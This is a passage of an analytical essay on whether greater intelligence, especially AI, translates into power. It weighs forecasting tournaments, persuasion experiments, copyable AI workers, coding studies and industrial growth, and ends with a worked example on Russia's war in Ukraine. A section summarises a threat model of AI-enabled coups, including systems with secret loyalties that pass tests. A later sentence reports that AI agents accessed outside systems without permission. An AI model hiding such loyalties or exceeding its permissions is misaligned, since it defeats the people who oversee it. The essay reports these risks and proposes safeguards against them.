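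"Indistinguishable" means only that the test found no clear difference, which doesn't show that there is none. The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

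Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions taken from such markets and found that no forecaster, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, reliably beat the price it had been given. A tie between humans and AI on these questions could mean that neither added much information to the market price.

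On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants predicted events such as the price of oil and the spread of a virus, and earned points for getting close to the truth early and staying close. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

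The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and a single cup is a small sample. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Even so, he no longer believes, as he did a year earlier, that AI could not compete with the best humans. He now thinks personal judgement matters less than he had believed, because an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

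Together, the results show that AI has roughly caught up with very good human forecasters. They do not yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not get meaningfully ahead. A tie could mean that both are near the limit of predictability, or that AI is still improving and has only just reached the human level. If AI forecasting stays at this level while other AI abilities improve, that will be good evidence that the remaining error is irreducible. But if AI systems pull ahead of new teams of superforecasters, that will show that the limit applied only to humans.

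Opinions differ on how much better forecasting could get. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a finding that prediction markets in 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for films, which suggests that the simple models may already be close to the best possible. The post still puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that considerable room for improvement remains. Noah Smith suggests that machines might also use patterns too complicated for people to write down.

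AI forecasts could increase a government's power even if they are no more accurate than before, because they are much cheaper than human ones. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, has already worked for the British government. But a good forecast is only useful to someone who can act on it. For example, a small country that knows the date of an invasion has time to mobilise, but it still needs an army.

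### Forecasting the effects of an action

Forecasters in the tournaments mostly predict what will happen, but a ruler needs to know what would happen if he acted differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes two harder kinds of forecast. A *conditional* forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some event occurs, and a *causal* forecast estimates how much difference that event would make to the outcome.

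Suppose a president asks whether protests are more likely if he raises police pay. Governments often raise police pay when they expect trouble, so an accurate conditional forecast may well be yes. But that forecast doesn't show whether raising pay would make protests more or less likely, so a president who kept pay low because of it would be making a mistake.

AI's success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the best humans. Causal forecasts are harder to test, because nobody can rerun a country's history. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing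 and see how the results differ.

Long-range forecasts are also largely untested, since a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check. AI companies can partly avoid the wait by giving a system only data from before a past cutoff date and asking it to predict what came next. They can repeat this test as often as they like, which no human forecaster can do. This weakens Hanania's objection that a model must be tested by controlling the world. But *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that such tests are prone to error because information from after the cutoff often leaks in.

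Tournament wins are therefore fairly good evidence that a government could use AI to predict events in the next few months, but much weaker evidence that it could use AI to work out which policy would keep it in power for ten years.

### Persuasion experiments

Barak and Edelman also doubted that superior intelligence would be a great advantage in manipulating people. They said cleverness helps little in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, more narrowly, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticised earlier persuasion experiments because participants had little or nothing to lose by changing their minds.

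*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far of AI and expert human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 typed conversations with either an AI system or a human, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a neutral chat on another topic.

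The human persuaders included debaters who had reached the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
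| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. In this setting, at least, persuasion does not level off at the human maximum.

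The advantage seems to have come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. These results partly support the sceptics, because they give little sign that AI had better arguments than a good debater. But whoever owns the system benefits from its speed as well as its intelligence.

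In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but donating part of a £1 bonus to a good cause is very different from acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made that objection to an earlier test with a £20 bonus. Their prediction about persuasion therefore remains largely untested.

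Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

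The effect could still decide a close election. Suppose a campaign's AI system talks to one voter in ten, and each point of agreement gained shifts one percentage point of those voters' votes, which is probably generous. Conversations on the eve of the election would move about 1.3 per cent of all votes, and conversations several months earlier only about 0.2 per cent. But few voters would spend 15 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot unless somebody paid them, as the researchers did. A rival campaign with its own AI system could also win back some of the votes.

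Opinion matters less directly in a dictatorship. A soldier may keep obeying his ruler even after an AI system has persuaded him to oppose the ruler, because he fears punishment and does not know whether his comrades would join him. A ruler can also block foreign chatbots and make his own available on every phone. The experiments tested persuasion between strangers in text, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could persuade a general to attempt a coup or a government to surrender.

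Companies that build AI may also gain influence by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could do this even if every campaign could use the best systems. A developer could tilt a public debate by letting campaigns use its system to argue for one side but not the other.

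## Allowing for intelligence that can be copied

If Putin wants another adviser as able as his best one, he has to find such a person, win their loyalty and wait while they learn the job. The owner of a capable AI system can start another copy on any spare computer, and the copy knows everything the original knew. Comparisons between human leaders leave this out because no leader has ever been able to simply buy more minds as good as the best one he had.

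Copying also makes it harder to separate intelligence from resources. A billionaire can double his fortune without becoming any cleverer, but if he can buy computing power to run more copies, the intelligence available to him grows with his fortune. The relevant case is then joint growth, where the two exponents add up.

### Copies, speed and shared mistakes

Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, but an AI company pays for training once and then pays only to run the copies. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train and each copy costs $10,000 a year to run. In the first year, a single copy would cost just over $1 billion, while a million copies would cost $11,000 each, including training.

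*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a system of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI workers by 25 each year, doubling it roughly every eleven weeks. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

The estimate probably overstates how fast the number of the best AI workers will grow. The tenfold figure is based partly on the price of matching the performance of a chatbot from late 2022, which fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in under three years. Most buyers want the newest system, which costs far more. Still, even fivefold growth a year would multiply the number of workers by about 3,000 in five years.

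Extra copies help most when the work divides into separate pieces. A thousand copies can read a thousand contracts in the time one copy takes to read one. Neither extra copies nor faster ones help much in a negotiation where each side has to wait for the other to reply.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 independent advisers each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. Their majority vote would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the advisers are copies that think alike and have read the same briefing, they all give the same answer, and the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time. A ruler who replaced a quarrelsome cabinet with copies of one AI system might therefore make worse decisions despite getting more analysis.

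### Automated firms

Patel expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary competition, rather than through one AI system outthinking the whole world. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. But having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire.

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Patel had already described how such a firm might work. Google could run a million copies of its best engineers. It could also copy a team that works well together and give it a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace 30,000 middle managers, and a central system could learn from everything the copies saw. An AI system with Musk's talents could copy itself to found 100 hardware companies, given $100 million for each.

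Patel does not think one firm would inevitably take over the economy. A very large company can lose touch with what customers want, and market profits and losses would still correct its plans. He says he is only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

If every company can rent the same engineers, however, renting them gives no company an advantage. Two supermarkets that both halve their costs with AI will pass much of the saving on to shoppers. A lasting advantage requires something that rivals can't rent. Patel suggests data and intellectual property. General Motors could run copies of engineers as good as Tesla's, but it could not get Tesla's self-driving software, or the millions of hours of driving data behind it, without stealing them. A company with far more chips than its rivals would have a similar advantage. Copying may therefore increase the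 power of people who own scarce assets, such as data or chips, more than that of clever people.

### What machines can do without being cleverer

In a July 2026 Noahpinion post, Noah Smith makes a similar case about productivity. He accepts that machines may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, but gives three reasons why they could still transform industry.

One reason is that a company can add more copies of an AI by building data centres out of its profits, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. A data centre the size of a football field could also steer a robot the size of an ant. A reader of Noahpinion objects that companies eventually stop buying other machines, which also wear out and have diminishing returns, and that AI hardware wears out especially fast. Smith doesn't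 expect output to explode, so the objection affects how far the process goes rather than whether it happens.

He also expects AI to gather know-how that nobody has written down. Besides Zeiss's mirrors, he gives the example of refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. China can cut off the world's supply partly because its refiners have spent forty years learning small tricks that foreigners don't know. An American refinery could record its workers with smart glasses and sensors, and an AI system could suggest improvements and learn from the ones that failed. The same reader doubts that recordings are enough, because they show what workers do without explaining why.

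If Smith is right about this, AI would shift power as well as add to it. An actor whose power depends on know-how that rivals lack, as China's does here, would lose some of that power when those rivals caught up.

Smith's third reason is that AI might exploit what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complex for people to state or teach. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind conversation and made little progress, yet AI systems now converse fluently, although nobody fully understands how. He wonders whether economics and politics contain similar regularities. The forecasting tournaments show little sign of them so far, since the best AI systems are roughly level with the best humans. But those systems read the news and weigh arguments much as a person would, so their results don't test the idea very well.

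### Code written and code shipped

Software is a good place to measure what extra mental work produces, because programmers record much of what they do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

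The simplest tools suggest the next few lines of code as a programmer types. Later ones are *AI agents*, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The table shows how much work developers did after adopting the tools, as a multiple of what they did before.

| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
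| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Dividing the logarithm of 1.3 by the logarithm of 2.8 gives an elasticity of about 0.25, so 1 per cent more coding activity went with about 0.25 per cent more finished software. If that elasticity held over a much wider range, a hundred times as many commits would bring only about three times as many releases. This is probably the clearest example of sublinear growth in the debate. The elasticity depends on what counts as mental work, though, and is only about 0.09 if lines of code are used instead of commits.

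Demirer and colleagues also report a figure of 0.25, but it measures something else, namely how easily AI output can substitute for human effort at the next stage. They fitted a weak-link model to the autocomplete results. In the fitted model, if output at one stage has grown by a factor *g* and people put no more effort into the next, output there grows by a factor *g′*, where

1/*g′*³ = 0.75/*g*³ + 0.25

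If *g* is infinite, *g′* is only about 1.6. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code to releases, shows that an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Autocomplete, which tripled the code, raised them by 10 per cent, so it had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from a tool that only writes code. Agents did better because they also help with the later stages, and Demirer and colleagues think the gap may narrow as AI takes over more of those stages.

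The study has several weaknesses. Developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to work harder, which would exaggerate its effect. However, Docker, a popular tool without AI, raised commits by only 23 per cent, compared with 109 per cent for supervised agents. Agents that work alone cannot publish releases, so the researchers credited them with none, which may make the 30 per cent figure too low. Releases also range from trivial updates to major new products.

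The researchers also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Poor quality could explain this, but so could people's limited time for apps. A company that wants influence over the public would face that limit on people's time however good its software was.

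### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of websites. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an unreleased AI model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. The translation took 11 days. At the peak, copies of the model wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model, so his account needs outside support. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding program and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

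The job still needed a lot of organisation. Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the copies began undoing each other's work, which is some evidence against Patel's expectation that copies would hardly ever miscommunicate. Sumner banned the commands that caused the trouble, divided 64 copies into four groups, and gave each group its own copy of the code. Two more copies checked every change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. This partly dealt with the problem of shared mistakes.

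In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely puts the cost of the rewrite at $165,000 at public prices, about one engineer's annual salary at a mid-sized American technology company. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year without AI. On these figures, AI made the rewrite about 33 times faster but only about three times cheaper, leaving out Sumner's own pay. An actor in a race may care much more about the speedup than the savings.

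The port went much better than the average project largely because nobody had to decide what to build. The new program had to do exactly what the old one did, and a test suite with a million checks could show whether it did. The work could also be split up by file, and Bun already had users. Gergely adds that Sumner knew the code very well and was highly motivated. Most new software has none of these advantages, so someone has to choose the features, review the code and find customers.

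The two cases also conflict less than they seem to, because their results are measured differently. Demirer and colleagues would have counted the port as about a million new lines of code and perhaps one release. Their figures average over many thousands of developers, while Bun is a single success that its owner had good reason to publicise. But Sumner says he would never have attempted the port without AI, and a count of releases doesn't measure the value of a project that used to be impossible.

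How much a ruler or company gains from extra copies of an AI depends on how much of the plan can be split into parts that a machine can check. Success is easy to recognize in codebreaking, when the message becomes readable, and in hacking, when the hacker gets in, but a general may not find out whether his plan was any good until the war is over.

### Machines that build machines

Copies of an AI system can't dig ore or pour concrete. If people have to do all the physical work, the supply of workers limits what any amount of thinking can achieve. Some writers expect AI to remove this limit by running robots and factories that make more robots and factories.

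Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three stages. First, AI systems guide human workers step by step, so that unskilled people can do skilled work. Robots then replace the workers, and Forethought thinks a fully automated industry could build a copy of itself in about a year with current physical technology. In the last stage, machines that assemble things on a microscopic scale might double in number in days or weeks. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued in interviews that growth could be similarly fast.

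An industry that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Energy use growing at that rate would take about 13 years to match all the sunlight reaching Earth. The world economy, at 3 per cent growth, takes about 23 years to double. Someone who began with a thousandth of the world's industry and doubled it yearly would overtake everyone else in about ten years if the others stood still, though they probably wouldn't.

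Living things show that no law of nature forbids machines that copy themselves. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in about two days using sunlight, water and a few minerals. But an automated factory would need computer chips, motors, bearings and hundreds of other parts, each made in a different kind of factory. If it could make 95 per cent of its own parts but had to buy the chips, it could grow only as fast as other companies could supply them, and a modern chip plant takes years to build.

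The doubling time also depends heavily on how quickly the machines earn back their own cost. Suppose a fifth of them wear out every year. If they can produce their own replacement value in one year, the stock grows by 80 per cent a year and doubles in about 14 months. If they need four years, the stock grows by only 5 per cent a year and takes 14 years to double. These machines don't exist yet, so we have to guess how long they would need, and if we are wrong by a few years, we could predict an industrial explosion when growth would be fairly ordinary.

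Forethought's estimate is useful for showing what technology might allow, but it is a poor forecast of what will happen soon. Factories need land, permits and power lines, and Fukuyama's point about building things and watching them fail applies to robots too. AI workers may also multiply much faster than factories. If the number of AI workers grew 25-fold each year while the number of factories doubled, after three years there would be about 15,600 times as many AI workers and eight times as many factories. Thinking would then be so plentiful that more of it would add very little, and whoever controlled the factories would have most of the power.

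A government has more ways than a company to speed up the growth of self-expanding industry. It can seize land, waive permits and order firms to supply parts, as governments did in the Second World War. Such industry would probably favour large states over AI systems that start with nothing.

### Rulers who no longer need people

A dictator depends on people who could refuse to help him. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to stop Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Better advice would not have replaced those troops, but a large supply of AI workers might have, if they could control weapons.

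Surveillance is the easiest part of the job to hand over to software. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people. At the price of $0.04 per million tokens, software could read 10,000 words a day from every one of them for about $8,500 a day in total. The software would make mistakes, and somebody would still have to arrest the suspects. But the reading can be divided almost perfectly among copies, so a ruler who doubled the number of copies could get through nearly twice as many messages.

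Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how AI could remove the need for human helpers altogether. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Armies and governments replace people with AI systems, because the systems are cheaper and faster and because rivals are doing the same.
2. A head of state or a general has the systems built to obey him personally. They follow orders that soldiers and officials would have refused.
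3. Alternatively, someone at an AI company builds in a secret loyalty. The systems behave normally in tests, so armies and ministries adopt them without knowing whom they really serve.
4. A few people in a company or government may also get sole use of the most capable systems. They could then put the equivalent of a huge expert staff to work on strategy, hacking, persuasion and new weapons while everybody else has something much weaker.
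5. The group seizes power, by turning the army against the government, building a force of its own or dismantling democratic checks from inside. Afterwards it needs few people to stay in power.

A plot doesn't need all of these steps. A president might rely on open obedience, while a company boss with no army would need secret loyalties or sole access.

Fewer accomplices also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 10 per cent chance of reporting him. If he needs 20 officers, his chance of going unreported is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI does most of the work and he needs only three people, his chance rises to about 73 per cent. The plotter is no more intelligent in the second case, so comparing the intelligence of past coup leaders would not reveal this danger.

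Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think rules and audits could prevent most of this. AI companies should train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and should let outsiders check for hidden loyalties. They should also share their most capable systems with several institutions, so no small group has sole use of them. Governments should set rules for official uses of AI, supervise the companies and buy military systems from several independent suppliers, so one corrupt supplier could not control the whole army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that data centres and chip production should be spread across democratic countries.

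Some of these measures work against other safety aims. Sharing a capable system widely makes a coup harder but gives more people the chance to misuse it, for instance to design a biological weapon. Giving access to courts, parliaments and rival agencies rather than the public would reduce this risk but not remove it.

There are also good reasons to doubt the first step. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and an armed robot's mistakes are among the most dangerous. If armies keep people in charge of weapons for decades, soldiers will still be able to refuse orders. But a country that feared losing a war might not wait, and a ruler who mainly wanted to control unarmed protesters could do so with fairly crude machines.

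A ruler with an AI army would need fewer people, but he would still depend on those who supply chips, repair power stations and maintain data centres. They could refuse to work, just as soldiers can. He could do without them only if industry were largely automated, which is why the speed of the industrial explosion matters so much.

He would also have to trust the machines. In 2026, AI agents at leading companies accessed outside systems without permission, so nobody can yet assume that they will stay within their orders. He might find an unreliable AI army more frightening than an unreliable human one, because every copy could go wrong at the same time.

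Amodei discusses the same danger in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He notes that present autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to what those people will do. Swarms of autonomous drones, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategists could together remove this limit. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democratic governments and AI companies, including his own.

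Amodei's main remedy is to keep advanced chips from China and let democracies use AI for their defence, while forbidding them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Anthropic sells AI to democratic governments, so this advice suits its business, though that doesn't make it wrong. A more serious difficulty is that if democracies gain a large lead over China, foreign dictators are less likely to dominate them, but a president or company boss at home has more power to abuse. His remedy therefore depends heavily on checks like those Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose, and a government would need to have them working before it had the lead.

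## Worked example: Putin and the war in Ukraine

After nearly five years of war, Putin still does not control Ukraine. The six questions give a mixed answer about whether greater intelligence would have changed that. Poor judgement was a major cause of the failure in 2022, but better thinking would only partly overcome the limits that stop Russia's army now, and perhaps only temporarily.

### What Putin wanted and what he holds

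The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, says in *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) that Putin wants to bring Ukraine back into Russia's sphere of influence, by annexing it or installing an ally in Kyiv. He also wants to stop NATO, the Western military alliance, from expanding eastward.

Putin expected to succeed quickly. In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues found that Russia planned to invade Ukraine over about ten days and then occupy the country to annex it by August 2022.

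CSIS estimated that by July 2026 Russia held about 118,000 square kilometres, or 20 per cent of Ukraine. It had taken about 75,000 of these since February 2022 and held the rest, including Crimea, before then. If power means land, Putin has gained some. But his opponents still govern in Kyiv. Their army is much stronger than it was before the invasion, most of Europe supports them, and Finland and Sweden have joined NATO. Judging by his own aims, Putin probably has less power over Ukraine than he had before he invaded.

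### What more effort has bought

The table compares the two countries' resources and losses. The spending figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and leave out weapons that other countries gave Ukraine. The losses are CSIS estimates for February 2022 to June 2026, and casualties include the dead, wounded and missing.

| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Population before the invasion | about 145 million | about 41 million |
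| Military spending, 2021 | $66 billion | $6 billion |
| Military spending, 2024 | $149 billion | $65 billion |
| Casualties | about 1.4 million | 525,000 to 625,000 |
| Deaths | 400,000 to 450,000 | 125,000 to 150,000 |

Russia more than doubled its military spending, but Ukraine's rose elevenfold, so Russia's advantage shrank from about 11:1 to 2.3:1. If the odds of winning a war depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, as in Tullock's contest function, Putin's odds fell even though his own resources grew. He caused much of this change, because Ukraine raised its spending in response to his attack.

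For a while, extra effort brought Russia extra land. Straight Arrow News' *Russia bears the brunt as Ukraine war casualties exceed 2 million* puts Russian military spending on personnel at about $39 billion in 2024 and more than $50 billion in 2025. Russia took 3,604 square kilometres in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Grinding War in Ukraine*. Spending rose by about 28 per cent and land gained by 34 per cent, so the elasticity of land gained with respect to spending was about 1.2. Each extra square kilometre cost about $9 million in pay and bonuses, slightly less than the average.

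Money explains only part of that improvement. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), another Washington research group, maps the front every day. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025) attributes the faster advance to a new way of organising operations, new technology and different assault tactics.

Russia's advance almost stopped in 2026. ISW figures in Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026) show a gain of about 119 square kilometres from January to October. Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on ISW's data, gives a net gain of 19.89 square kilometres for November.

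| Period | Land gained per month (square kilometres) | Russian casualties per month | Casualties per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 403 | about 35,000 | about 86 |
| January to October 2026 | 12 | at least 35,000 | about 3,000 |
| November 2026 | 20 | about 68,000 | about 3,400 |

The casualties for 2025 are a CSIS estimate. The middle row combines CSIS's minimum of 30,000 a month for the first half of 2026 with Ukrainian claims for the later months. The November figure is a claim by Ukraine's General Staff, which counts only the dead and seriously wounded.

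Between 2025 and November 2026, monthly casualties roughly doubled and monthly gains fell by 95 per cent. Treating casualties as the input gives an elasticity of about −4.4, which would imply that Russia could advance by sending fewer men. This figure does not measure what effort achieves, because Ukraine's defences improved over the same period and partly caused the casualties. An analyst comparing 2024 with 2025 would conclude that Russian power grew faster than Russian resources, but would conclude the opposite from comparing 2025 with 2026.

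Forecasts that assume a constant pace have the same weakness. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* (2025) calculated that Russia could take the rest of the Donetsk region by August 2027 if it kept advancing at the same rate, but its rate of advance changed. At its average pace in 2025, Russia would have needed about 100 years to conquer the rest of Ukraine. But armies sometimes collapse, and Russia seized about 115,000 square kilometres in the first five weeks of the war.

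### How uncertain the figures are

Both governments hide their own losses and exaggerate the enemy's. According to National Herald's *Combined casualties in Russia's war on Ukraine could soon hit 2 million* (2026), Russia has admitted to little more than 6,000 deaths, but by January 2026 journalists and volunteers had confirmed more than 160,000 by name. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast* (2026) describes leaked Russian records of nearly 500,000 military deaths up to September 2026. Barrett's *Estimates of Russians killed in Ukraine surpass all combined US war deaths* (2026) gives a figure of more than 700,000 deaths.

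The land figures also vary, even when they come from the same institute. For December 2025, 112.ua reports an ISW rate of 15 square kilometres a day, or about 465 for the month, while The European Conservative's *2025 Saw Russia’s Biggest Battlefield Advances Since 2022* (2026) gives 244. Choosing between gross and net gains matters even more. In November 2026, Russian troops seized or consolidated about 197 square kilometres, while Ukraine cleared about 214, including some land that Russians had entered but did not control. The gross figure gives about 350 casualties per square kilometre instead of 3,400.

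The 2025 figure of 86 casualties per square kilometre could easily be wrong by a factor of two. *Russia pays staggering price for inches of Ukraine, ISW says* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian official who put it at 167 in June of that year. Even so, casualties per square kilometre were much higher in 2026. The gross figure of 350 is twice the highest estimate for 2025, and the net figure is about twenty times that estimate.

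### The failed assault on Kyiv

Russia's first assault on Ukraine is a better test of the value of intelligence than the war of attrition that followed, which reveals little because both sides keep learning. Putin made the main decision himself, and events soon showed whether his assumptions were right.

Some of the planning was clever. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that Russia deceived Ukraine about where the main attack would come and outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about 12 to 1. But the secrecy that made this possible also meant that many of the troops who had to carry out the plan learned of it too late to prepare. A worse problem was that the plan relied on speed and had no alternative if the advance slowed. When Ukraine's government stayed and its army fought, Russian columns got stuck on a few roads while Ukraine mobilised. By early April 2022 Russia had withdrawn from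 around Kyiv.

The plan also assumed that most Ukrainians would be passive and that enough officials would collaborate. In his New Atlantis essay, Elkus explains how Putin came to believe this. Putin planned largely alone, sidelined military and policy advisers, and relied on networks of agents to find collaborators and stir up unrest. The agents, the spies who ran them and the senior officers above them all had reasons to report what their superiors hoped to hear. Elkus also blames bad military planning and bad luck.

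Anyone with access to the news could have found better information. In December 2021 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians what they would do if Russian troops entered their town. About a third said they would resist with weapons, and about a fifth said they would join demonstrations, strikes or other civil resistance. People do not always do what they tell pollsters, but a third of Ukraine's adults was roughly ten million people.

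The planners should also have worried about the size of their force. According to a rule of thumb from the RAND researcher James Quinlivan, holding down a hostile population can take 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 people. For Ukraine, that would be about 820,000, and American estimates of the invasion force did not exceed 190,000. The invasion could therefore work only if most Ukrainians accepted it. A more intelligent planner could have noticed that he needed another 600,000 men, but he would still have had no way to produce them.

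This is strong evidence that a lack of intelligence limited Putin. He predicted badly, so he chose a goal his army could not reach. Better thinking would very probably have helped him.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, well-informed people with no fear of Putin made part of the same mistake. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Honest advisers might therefore have warned Putin about the long occupation and still assured him that he would capture Kyiv. Second, the most valuable advice would probably have been not to invade. Taking it would have saved him hundreds of thousands of soldiers and left him with more power than he has now, but it would not have given him Ukraine.

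### Which limits bind now

Russia's army is probably limited most by drones, which find and strike most of what moves in a strip 20 to 40 kilometres wide along the front. CSIS cites estimates that drones cause more than 90 per cent of Russian casualties. Small groups of infantry try to slip through the strip, but few get far. The extra men Russia sent in late 2026 gained less land than would be expected if a shortage of men were the main limit.

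The strip can be crossed, and Ukraine got across part of it in September 2026. In an attack called Operation Vivaldi, its drones first cut Russian supply lines and then hit the Russian drone pilots as armoured vehicles moved forward. By the Ukrainian commander's own count, his forces retook 107 square miles (about 277 square kilometres) by mid-October, more than twice what Russia gained in the first ten months of the year. He had one of Ukraine's best corps and ample equipment, but the order in which he used them also mattered a good deal. A Russian planner with a similar idea might also have broken through.

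A better method may give only a brief advantage. Russia's new methods in 2025 gained it land for a year, until Ukraine responded with drones that could hit lorries far behind the front. One of these, the Hornet, costs about $6,000, flies up to 150 kilometres and uses AI to recognise its targets, so jamming its satellite signal does not stop it. Russia has a specialist drone unit, Rubikon, which hunts Ukrainian drone operators. Superior intelligence would help most if it let one side repeatedly adapt faster than the other.

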